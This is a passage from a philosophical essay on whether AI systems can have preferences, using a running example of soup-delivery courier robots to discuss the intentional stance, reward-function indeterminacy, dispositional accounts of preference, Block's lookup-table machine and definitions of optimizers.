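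The measure of simplicity matters too. If the observer considers every possible program as a device, some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so an agent description can never be shorter than the best device description by more than the length of the planner. One could penalize devices for slow computation, but this may favour the agent model too much, since its planning is not penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complex goals to compensate. They also apply the approach informally to Dennett's examples. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the two descriptions are about equally simple. The neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo does not look ahead, but describing it as wanting to win at Go is far shorter than listing its weights.

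These were very small worlds. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tried a related method in more complex environments and also looked at the policies' internals.

### Consistent stories about a machine

Another approach requires only a coherent interpretation of a machine, not one that predicts better than physics. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know the machine's internal dynamics. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker must infer the hidden state of the world from observations. The machine counts as solving a POMDP if we can map its internal states to beliefs that change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and if its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs and the problem's rewards.

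For example, suppose a courier takes readings from a sensor that is right 80% of the time about whether Medium is closed. It takes readings until the soup is ready. Its only memory is a counter n, which starts at 0, rises by one after each "closed" reading and falls by one after each "open" reading. If Medium was initially as likely to be closed as open and the readings are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of closure by 4 for each "closed" reading and divides them by 4 for each "open" one. We can therefore interpret the counter as a belief that the odds of closure are 4ⁿ to 1, and this interpretation stays consistent whatever the sensor reports. If the courier avoids Medium whenever n is at least 2, it acts like an agent that thinks the trip is worthwhile unless closure is more than 85% likely.

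The interpretation isn't unique. We can equally well suppose that the courier takes its sensor to be right 90% of the time, which makes the odds 9ⁿ to 1, and thinks the trip worthwhile unless closure is more than 95% likely. The sensor's real accuracy doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs only to be consistent, even if they are false. But they also require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes most real creatures and machines.

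In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ignore a system's internal states and consider only how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. An observer attributes to the system an imagined environment, which represents its beliefs, and a success event, which represents its goal. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the chance of succeeding at least once.

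The beliefs we attribute to a system can depend on its goal. Suppose a courier succeeds if at least one of two bowls arrives hot, but it can't tell whether the first one did. There is a 90% chance that the first bowl arrived hot, in which case the second can be delivered by the left corridor. If the first bowl went cold, the second can be delivered only by the right corridor. The courier should go right, because if the first bowl arrived hot, the courier has already succeeded and its choice doesn't matter. Anyone who watched it turn right might say it firmly believed the first bowl had gone cold. McGregor and colleagues prove that one can always attribute beliefs that update this way, on the evidence plus the assumption that success has not yet happened, at least when the system has no limits on its memory or computation.

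Their other main result is that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best policy for some imagined environment and goal, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect agents by behaviour. For any such policy, an observer can imagine a world in which the system loses all chance of success the first time it departs from what it actually does. This resembles the proof that every policy maximizes some reward function, except that the observer also supplies the beliefs. McGregor and colleagues call this result a kind of no-go theorem and name *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper that contains the proofs, questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

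The theorem rules out a sharp line, but we can still compare how well different descriptions compress the behaviour. Saying "it wants to make exactly these moves" takes about as many words as listing the moves, so a Bayesian who gives long descriptions low prior odds will rarely choose it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which permissible attribution is better or more natural. They suspect that the answer has to do with limits on memory and computation. Such limits do change the results. A driver who can't remember how many exits he has passed may do best to choose at random, so a randomized policy can be uniquely best among those open to him.

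### Many objectives, one behaviour

Even if a goal model predicts behaviour perfectly, models with different goals may predict it equally well. Some of these differences are trivial. For example, the planning courier would choose the same routes if its designers doubled every score or added 100 to each.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a much larger freedom in 1999, while studying how to give learning systems helpful extra rewards without changing what they should learn. In most reinforcement learning, a reward loses value with each step of delay, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much of its value remains. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number. For every move from a state s to a state s′, add

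γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The three proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other kind of addition is safe in every possible environment.

Suppose a courier is in either the kitchen or the library, and at each step can stay or move. It gets a reward of 1 whenever a step ends in the library. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 0 for the kitchen and 4 for the library.

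| Step | Original reward | Reward with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to library | 1 | 3 |
| Library to library | 1 | −1 |
| Library to kitchen | 0 | −4 |

Under the original rewards, the best policy is to go to the library and stay there, which is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 from either room. Under the new rewards, staying in the library forever is worth −2, but leaving is worth −3 at best. From the kitchen, going to the library is still worth 2, and waiting a step is worth at most 1. The best policy is the same because the additions cancel. The courier loses at each step what it gained on entering the room, so the total changes only by −Φ of the room where it started. That amount is the same for every policy, so it can't change which is best.

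Yet the two reward functions seem to describe different characters. On the first, the courier likes being in the library, while on the second, every moment there is unpleasant and it stays only because leaving would be worse. No observation of this courier in these two rooms could tell us which is right. But if it became more patient, with γ at 0.9 and the numbers in the table unchanged, the first reward function would still send it to the library, while the second would now keep it in the kitchen.

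All this assumes that the system chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, good or bad, that turns the reward function into a policy. Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

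Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural response, choosing the simplest pair, does not help. Every compatible pair has to generate the observed policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself, yet a few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward for doing whatever the policy does. A sensible account of a person, with separate information about what she values and where she goes wrong, is likely to be longer than either.

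Worse, each sensible account has a reversed version of almost the same length that predicts the same choices. Suppose the planning courier's formula is reversed, so that slow and spilled deliveries score well, and the courier always picks the lowest score. The three routes now score 8, 7 and 9, and it picks Medium as before. On this reading, the courier wants to deliver soup late and spilled, but always picks the route it wants least. Rubinstein and Salant invented a man who consistently brings about what he wants least as an exception, but anyone's behaviour can be described this way.

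Watching the system in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can be perverse in those as well. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the system's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy a helper follows has at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with the system's behaviour. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

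### How much indeterminacy is harmless?

The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose views on interpretation are close to Dennett's, thought this sort of freedom was nothing to worry about. Air can be at 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius without contradiction, and nobody concludes from this that temperature is unreal. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson argues that different interpretations of a person can likewise capture the same facts in different ways.

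This is plainly right about doubling the courier's scores or adding 100 to them. It is also mostly right about the 1999 result, provided that preferences are about whole courses of action. From any given starting point, the two reward functions rank every course in the same order, and their totals differ by a constant, as if the zero on a thermometer had been moved. If preferences are about moments, though, the two functions differ on whether being in the library is good, and the comparison with temperature fails. It fails completely for the mirror image, because wanting hot soup and wanting cold soup are in no sense two scales for one quantity.

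Dennett calls Davidson's analogy flawed and accepts a more radical indeterminacy than Davidson does. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but each dismisses different failures as noise. They may disagree even about whether she will take her own life. If she does, Brown was right about that, but Jones may have been right just as often about other things, and neither may be able to improve by learning from the other's successes. According to Dennett, there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. In another passage, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett calls it most improbable that two such equally good interpretations would arise.

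Dennett has a better answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the intentional stance never relied on behaviour and simplicity alone. Someone who takes the stance starts by assuming that the system is rational and has the desires it ought to have, and revises this only when they must. That assumption rules out from the start the interpretation on which the courier wants to ruin the soup and always fails. The result is therefore better read as a proof that the view needs this assumption, its most controversial part, than as a refutation.

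How well we can judge what a system ought to want depends on the system. For an animal, Dennett can appeal to natural selection and the needs of survival, which tell us roughly what it ought to want. For the planning courier, we can appeal to the purpose of a soup delivery. If we don't know a machine's purpose, or its training may have given it some other aim, we have much less basis for that judgment, and the indeterminacy is no longer confined to improbable cases.

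### Preferences in the eye of the beholder

If having preferences means being predictable in a certain way, they may seem to depend on who is predicting. Dennett considered this problem for beliefs by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict the stock market particle by particle. We would be as transparent to them as thermostats are to us. He replied that if they therefore saw us as having no beliefs, they would miss patterns in human behaviour that are perfectly objective but visible only from the intentional stance (quoted in beim Graben, 2018, *Contextual emergence of intentionality*).

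beim Graben offers a real case in which the observers are in the Martians' position. Physicists put tiny nickel spheres on the surface of water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled into snakes, and a snake that picked up a plastic bead began to swim about and snatch other spheres, growing and speeding up as it did so. Mechanics, electromagnetism and the theory of fluids explain it completely, but one of the discoverers still joked about its bad temper. Knowing the physics clearly doesn't stop anyone from taking the intentional stance. But the snake swims erratically, and it is doubtful that "it is hungry" predicts much about where it will go next. A description can be irresistible without being informative.

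Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept the relativity. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices about where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become one if it were made precise.

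*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than the system. It proposes instead that genuine agents process information in a way that simpler systems do not. The objection is incomplete, because a property can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective, as speed does. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined their frames mathematically. Without such rules, two people who disagree about whether a robot has goals can't tell whether they are describing the same fact.

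The account in *Real Patterns* is easier to defend than the one from 1971. If a pattern is real whenever a shorter description exists, its existence doesn't depend on the speed of an observer's computer or how good their memory is. The observer still chooses which of several real patterns to use. Someone who wants quick, rough predictions may reasonably choose a simpler pattern than someone who must avoid mistakes.

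### What the stance adds for the couriers

A dispatcher who has the four rows that list the couriers' choices can predict every delivery. Assuming that a courier wants fast, safe deliveries gives the same four predictions, so the intentional stance adds nothing here. In the terms of *Agents and Devices*, both models give each choice a probability of 1, so observing more deliveries doesn't change the odds between the two models.

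The ranking would have helped a little earlier on, when the dispatcher had seen only part of the table. Specifying one of the 24 choice rules for three routes takes about 4.6 bits, but specifying one of the 6 rankings takes only 2.6, so a dispatcher who assumed that the choices followed a ranking could use the rows already seen to guess the rest. The advantage grows quickly with the number of routes. With ten routes, a table needs a row for each of the 1,013 menus of two or more routes, but the ranking that predicts all those choices takes only about 22 bits to specify.

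So far we have considered only choices that the three couriers share, so they must get the same verdict. They differ once travel times and risks can change. If each route could have any of ten travel times and ten levels of risk, a complete table of the planning courier's choices would need four million rows. The description "it wants fast, safe deliveries and knows the current figures" can replace all those rows, and on Dennett's view this courier has a preference for such deliveries.

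There is no reason to credit the table courier with a preference, because the design stance is the better way to predict its behaviour. This courier takes Medium however dangerous it becomes. An interpreter could say that it also wants safe deliveries but believes that the risk on Medium is still 5%. Since no evidence would ever change this belief, that explanation only restates the row in the table at greater length.

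The trained courier has encountered only one set of figures, so we can't tell from its four familiar choices which of the other two it resembles. The relevant test is whether it would adapt if its routes led to different results. *Discovering Agents* presents this test as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it.

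## Preference as a disposition sensitive to beliefs and costs

Salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. A standing tendency like this is a disposition, and many philosophers think that desires and preferences are dispositions to act. On this view, a courier's preferences consist partly in how it would respond to new conditions. What the courier prefers depends on the courier itself, not on which description an observer finds useful, and the same disposition could exist in a brain, a committee or an electronic circuit.

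### How desires work with beliefs

In the simplest version of the view, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains, this wrongly implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Most defenders therefore make the disposition depend on beliefs. On this version, Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one, such as going to the fridge or the shop, or asking a friend.

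According to Robert Stalnaker's 1984 formula, quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a person desires P if she is disposed to do things that would tend to bring P about in a world where her beliefs were true. This allows for false beliefs. Suppose someone reaches for a tin marked "tea" that contains coffee. She won't get tea, but she would if she were right about the tin, so the formula correctly implies that she wants tea. We can extend the formula to preferences by saying that she prefers tea to coffee if, when she believes she can have either, she is disposed to do what she thinks will get her tea.

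Beliefs don't remove every difficulty. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who serves that way because the belief makes him nervous. He has no desire to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing actions that satisfy it, which the player's belief does not. It also seems relevant that he wouldn't give up anything, even a penny, for the chance to double-fault. (Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on radios without seeing any good in it, raises a separate problem about evaluation.)

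In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who wants milk with her cookie but leaves the milk in her fridge alone because it is spoiled. She thinks it is the only milk she can get, so she is not disposed to do whatever she believes will get her milk. They conclude that she does want milk, but that only some ways of drinking it would satisfy her. The words we use for a desire can therefore be broader than the disposition. If we say that a courier "wants to deliver soup", we still have to find out which deliveries it would refuse.

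Stalnaker's formula also risks circularity, because it defines desire in terms of belief, while a belief's effect on action depends on desire. A belief that it is raining leads someone to take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. David Lewis avoided this by defining both at once. We collect everyday platitudes about the mind, such as "people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want". We then replace "belief" and "desire" with x and y, and say that there are states x and y that relate to perception, to action and to each other in all these ways. A desire is whatever state fills the place of y. The definition no longer uses the words it defines, and it leaves open what the states are made of.

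### The comparison with electrons

Lewis thought decision theory systematized the same platitudes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, quote this remark and argue that preferences are real states that economists posit to explain choices, much as physicists posit electrons to explain tracks in a cloud chamber. They think the opposing view partly comes from confusing a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Likewise, economists could use only choices as evidence and still have theories about the states that explain those choices.

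Their main argument starts from our best theories of economic decisions, which contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences, which motivate action, and beliefs, which represent the world. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that what their best theories require is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept that preferences are real.

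Dietrich and List's argument is persuasive about people, but it supports attributing preferences to a system only if the best theory of that system needs them. For the table courier, the list of rows is a better theory, and it doesn't include preferences.

### Guala's belief-dependent dispositions

Francesco Guala agrees that preferences are real and explain choices, but denies that they are always mental. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), Guala calls them belief-dependent dispositions and represents a dispositional explanation like this:

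C [+ causal basis] → B

C is the set of circumstances that trigger the behaviour B. For preferences, C includes beliefs, so if Tony wrongly thinks his favourite pizzeria is closed, he can act on the same preference by going elsewhere. The causal basis is whatever inside the system makes C lead to B. It is in brackets because someone can use the disposition to explain the behaviour without knowing how the causal basis works, just as a cook can know that salt dissolves without knowing about ions.

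One advantage of treating preferences as dispositions is that a single preference can have several causes. Suppose that Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he felt revulsion. The second time, he remembered the food poisoning and decided against it. By the third, refusing had become a habit and he didn't think about it. Guala argues that it is still correct to say that Tony has one preference, for not eating pepperoni pizza.

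The disadvantage is that dispositions don't explain how anything works. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Guala therefore distinguishes explaining behaviour by preferences from explaining the preferences themselves. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes people as more sensitive to losses than to gains, measured from a reference point that is often the status quo. Economists use these preferences to predict choices, and psychologists can investigate why people have them.

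Costs matter as much as beliefs. Tony's preference for Pizza Vesuvio explains why he usually eats there, but also why he would stop if it charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. Guala contrasts this with a cocaine habit that continues whatever the drug costs, which choice theory can't explain. (Guala adds that even addicts are rarely so indifferent to price.)

### Committees, mice and crabs

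Guala's main evidence that preferences need not be psychological is a university hiring committee. Its three members rank the candidates as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

The rules require a series of majority votes between pairs. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form a cycle, although each member has a consistent ranking.

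People in Kenneth May's experiment who chose between possible spouses in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, probably did so because picking whoever is better on most qualities takes less effort than weighing them all together. The committee's circle comes from its voting rules, so changing the rules might remove it, but presenting the candidates differently won't.

Unlike the revealed-preference view, Guala's account doesn't require a single ranking, so the committee can have preferences despite the circle. Its preferences between pairs are clear, but what it prefers when all three candidates are available is less clear, because who gets the job depends on the order of the votes. If it votes first on Smith and Jones, Smith wins and then loses to Brown. If it starts with Jones and Brown, Jones wins and then loses to Smith.

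For animals, Guala relies on experiments in which researchers changed the cost of an option. When mice had to work for different types of water, the amount they worked for followed a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs that received electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala concludes that mice and crabs have genuine preferences, because researchers can vary costs and benefits to find the point where an animal is indifferent between two options.

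Functionalists such as Dietrich and List might accept all of this and call these preferences mental, since functionalists identify mental states by the role they play. (Dietrich and List themselves make only the weaker claim that playing the role is a sign of a mental state.) Guala objects that this makes "mental" too broad to be useful to scientists. No single science explains why people, committees, crabs and robots have the preferences they do, and Guala suggests the slogan "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". The dispute is partly about a word, as Guala admits, but it affects where to look for explanations. Both sides could agree that a robot with the right dispositions has preferences.

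In 2023, even Daniel Hausman, who regards human preferences as subjective evaluations, called Guala's argument compelling. He conceded that committees, animals and robots may have preferences in the sense of belief-dependent dispositions, although with a different causal basis. He now limits the mental account to human preferences.

### What the disposition must include

Something can respond systematically to costs without having a preference. A nail doesn't prefer a strong magnet to a weak one, even though pulling it off the strong one takes more force, and an experimenter could measure that difference as precisely as a crab's reluctance to leave its shell.

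The nail's response to a pull doesn't depend on any information that could be mistaken or corrected. By contrast, Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* describes a nursing robot that knows which drawer contains a patient's pills. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot still goes to the old drawer. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks who moved the pills or starts to search.

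The robot's search also shows that it can pursue the same goal in a new way, as Janet does when she asks a friend for a mango because the shop is shut. A stutter serves no goal that the speaker would pursue in another way if stuttering failed.

Finally, the disposition must last. Guala notes that dispositions support useful generalizations only if they have stable features. Schwitzgebel found in 2025 that ChatGPT 4.5, since replaced by much stronger models, sometimes said that waffles were better than eggs, sometimes said the opposite and sometimes declined to choose. No stable preference for waffles could explain those answers. A preference need not be permanent, since people can grow tired of waffles, but a ranking that changes every time someone asks can't help predict the next choice.

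### A machine with an answer for everything

These requirements concern only what a system does or would do. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine to show that meeting such requirements is not enough for intelligence. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and keep those that form a conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They might give the replies a consistent character by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.

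The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block extends the idea to a robot whose senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs. In a finite time, it can receive only finitely many input sequences, so programmers could in principle store a response to each one.

Such a robot would respond to changed costs and new information, using new means to the same aims, because its table would cover all these cases. Block's argument is about intelligence, but it extends naturally to preferences. If Aunt Bertha prefers sherry to tea, the robot will ask for sherry whenever she would. Yet the preference seems to be hers, and the programmers have merely copied it into the table.

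Block accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up stored answers, so accusing him of prejudice against unfamiliar minds does not answer his argument.

A defender of dispositions could accept that the robot has preferences, but a better response is to limit what may go inside Guala's brackets. We could require a common cause for many of the system's responses, as when one change to the planning courier's formula alters its choices among many sets of routes. In Block's robot, each response has its own entry, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. This restriction still allows brains, committees and circuits to have preferences, but behaviour alone can't then prove that a system has them.

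Behaviour can still be very good evidence. A robot that received one of ten readings each second could receive 10⁶⁰ different sequences in its first minute, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. If a real machine copes well with a wide range of new situations, it isn't looking up its responses in a complete table.

### What explains the disposition?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that the causal basis of a disposition provides all the important explanation. Their subject is belief, but they assume that other attitudes work in a similar way. A disposition to act needs an event to trigger it, just as a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they ask what this event involves. They argue that it can't be a particular kind of brain state, because researchers have found no brain area that corresponds to a given belief. If it is the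 activation of a mental representation, dispositionalists are relying on their main rivals' explanation.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support this with a card-sorting experiment. People who have to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form in which people represent the task, since the second group has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositional theorist can add "sorts slowly" to the description of the second group, but this doesn't explain why the group is slow.

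This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the dispositions need no further explanation. It is less damaging to Guala, who expects other sciences to investigate their causal basis and doubts that it is the same in every case. The hiring committee, for example, prefers Smith to Jones because of three separate rankings and a voting rule. Before the vote, that preference may not be represented anywhere, even in the members' minds.

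Schwitzgebel argues that what someone believes depends on their dispositions, not on the inner workings that produce them. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend's taste for buying some. Similarly, someone with all the dispositions of an extravert is an extravert whatever their brain is like. Suppose Trina and Jordan share all the dispositions about dungarees but have very different inner workings, and we say only Trina "believes" that dungarees are hideous. We would soon need a word for what they have in common, because this is what we usually want to know about people. Schwitzgebel adds that a general account of belief shouldn't depend on the details of human minds, since it may have to cover AI systems and aliens.

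However, Schwitzgebel's surface includes conscious experience, so a robot with the right behaviour but no experience would be at best an in-between case of a believer. Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*" for the part of belief that doesn't involve consciousness. A delivery robot could then believe* that a pavement is closed, and a courier could similarly prefer* one route to another. But Block's robot would have preferences* too, so Schwitzgebel's approach avoids Block's conclusion only by using a weaker word.

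The practical case for the word "preference" is strong, since a dispatcher mainly needs to know what a robot will do. But that includes what it would do in situations that haven't occurred yet, and looking inside the robot may be the quickest way to find out.

### From a yes-or-no question to a profile

If a system can meet some requirements and fail others, it may be more informative to describe its abilities separately. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does this for agency with five dimensions:

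- goal-directedness, or pursuing some states and avoiding others
- autonomy, or acting without someone else's prompting and learning from the world
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
- planning, or making decisions that depend on one another over time
- intentionality, or acting for reasons, which may require reflecting on them

One system counts as more of an agent than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each is higher on a different dimension, neither is more of an agent overall. All the dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness, and Dung treats having goals as interchangeable with having preferences. Even bacteria qualify as minimally goal-directed because they reliably avoid harmful substances.

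The higher level of goal-directedness requires a system to represent the value of outcomes separately from what its actions lead to, and to combine the two when it chooses. A system that has only learned which actions tend to work, without representing their outcomes, can still show preferences of the lower kind. Whether a system has preferences thus becomes a question of how much its behaviour depends on what it registers about outcomes. Dung's profile shows what two people may disagree about when they discuss a robot's preferences, though it doesn't settle how much dependence is enough for a particular purpose.

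The planning courier scores higher than the table courier on goal-directedness, because it calculates each route's value from the expected delay and risk. The trained courier arguably scores higher than the planning courier on autonomy, because it learned its choices instead of receiving a formula. If the planning courier is also more goal-directed than the trained one, neither is more of an agent overall.

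### What the couriers would do

Small changes to the campus would test the requirements, but the couriers' ordinary deliveries don't. Suppose all three routes are open at first, and someone enters any new figures into the planning courier's memory.

| Change | Table courier | Planning courier | Trained courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium takes two minutes longer | Takes Medium | Takes Short | Unknown |
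| A faulty sensor reports that Medium is closed | Takes Short | Takes Short | Takes Short |
| A footbridge opens, with a time of 5 minutes and a 2% risk | Takes Medium | Takes the footbridge | Unknown |
| Nothing changes for a month | Takes Medium | Takes Medium | Takes Medium |

The planning courier has a preference for fast, safe deliveries, although a modest one. Its trade-offs are as systematic as those of the mice. A one-minute delay on Medium lowers that route's score to −8, the same as Short's, so an experimenter could find the point of indifference without seeing the formula. The courier uses the footbridge because it scores −5.4, but the courier depends on someone else to tell it about new possibilities, unlike Janet when she looks for a mango.

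The table courier responds to information about which routes are open, and its choices are perfectly stable. But it ignores changes in delay and risk, and it can't use the footbridge. It is disposed to take Medium, but it lacks the wider disposition that would make this a preference for fast, safe deliveries. If its designers added a row for every possible combination of routes and figures, it would pass the same tests as the planning courier. Whether it would then have a preference depends on whether we accept Block's objection to stored answers.

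The trained courier may have learned to weigh delay against risk, or only to favour Medium. If the network takes the delay and risk figures as inputs, an engineer can find out which by changing one figure at a time and checking whether the courier's choices change.

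## Preference as an objective the system represents

Some philosophers and computer scientists would say that a system prefers one outcome to another only if some state inside it represents its objective and guides its choices because of what it represents. Ned Block's imaginary robot would ask for sherry whenever Aunt Bertha would, because programmers had stored a suitable response to everything that could happen to it, but nothing in it represents the aim of getting sherry. The planning courier's formula looks like an obvious example of a state that does represent an objective. But the view still needs an account of what counts as representing one, since almost every state of a machine carries information about something.

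### Carrying information and using it

The rings of a tree carry information about its age, which a forester can use but the tree can't. The philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of thought and action on a similar difference. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. From the start, the bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, but at first this state is informative only to an onlooker, such as a scientist with an electrode. The bird then tries some pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state.

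For Dretske, the pecking is now an action, because it meets three conditions:

- Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The third condition matters most. If the state had occurred with gravel instead of red pellets, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird wouldn't have formed the habit. The state therefore causes pecking partly because it indicates red pellets, and Dretske concludes that it represents them.

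These conditions describe something closer to a belief than a preference, but the contrast also applies to scores. The planning courier takes Medium because the −7 in its memory is higher than −8 and −9. If someone painted "−7" on the courier's lid, a mechanic could learn just as much from the paint, but the paint would not affect the route.

### Drives and preferences

A state can guide behaviour without being anything like a preference. When hair cells on a cockroach's head detect a gust of air, they trigger it to run away. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls this link between one cue and one response a detection system. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) sets out Sterelny's account of how something like belief evolved from these systems. Reed warblers have to tell their own eggs from those of cuckoos, which gain by fooling them. No single cue is reliable, so the birds seem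 to combine an egg's size, colour and shape with when it appeared and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An animal that combines cues like this, and can respond in more than one way, has a state that tracks the world without controlling any particular action.

Sterelny denies that the same story explains desires. All the parts of an animal share its reproductive success, so a stomach gains nothing by sending the brain false signals. Signals of need such as thirst should therefore be trustworthy, and a built-in order of priority among such drives can usually decide what the animal does. A courier robot that always heads for the charger when its battery runs low, whatever it is carrying, would work this way and would not need to represent how good the results would be.

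Sterelny has a more demanding notion of preferences, in which they represent states of the outside world as goals. A creature that has preferences can rank them, learn new ones and work out how to achieve them. Preferences help the creature meet needs its ancestors never had, and let it compromise where its strongest drive would otherwise win. Sterelny thinks that few species have preferences and that even humans have only partly moved beyond drives. *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) also distinguishes desires from basic drives by how they influence action.

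Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be poor ones. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors for detecting digestible sugar. The human sense of temperature depends on unevenly distributed receptors. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every heat receptor, the cheeks have four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine such signals, much as the warbler combines cues about eggs.

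Even with perfect signals, an animal would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and these options differ in effort and danger. Similarly, chess players can see the whole board and still find it hard to choose a move. A fixed order of drives may work well enough in many situations, but Spurrett argues that selection can favour a more general sensitivity to the returns from actions. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* adds that representing the world isn't worthwhile unless something also sets priorities among the available activities. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Spurrett*, agrees that detecting possible actions is no use without some way to prioritize them.

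Spurrett also thinks that Sterelny tried to explain the wrong thing. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) takes preferences to represent the expected values of states, actions or state-action pairs. On this view, working out the means to an end takes a further skill, which is simulating what would happen and applying the same values to the results.

The planning courier has a value for each route, which is what Spurrett asks for. Sterelny's standard is harder for it to meet, because it never works out a chain of steps towards a goal, and its formula has no term for soup. If the courier prefers anything, it prefers fewer minutes and a lower percentage, not the hot lunch, which only people have in mind.

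### Searching by an objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues set a similar requirement for machines, counting a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. By this definition the planning courier is an optimizer and the table courier isn't, although both always choose the highest-scoring option.

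Daniel Filan's bottle cap example shows why someone might want such a strict definition. Under a looser definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is met better with the system in place than with it absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap passes this test, since more water stays in a bottle with a cap than without one. But the cap is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted to keep the water in.

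Filan's liver example is harder to dismiss than his bottle cap, which arguably never looked like an optimizer because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply. Livers are complicated, and almost any change in how one works would leave its owner too ill to earn money. Yet nobody thinks that a liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance. We have to look at how the organ works to see that money plays no part in it.

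The looser definition also excludes some real optimizers, as Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a second courier stands ready to make the same delivery if the planning courier breaks down. The soup would then arrive just as quickly and safely without the planning courier, even though that courier still compares the routes.

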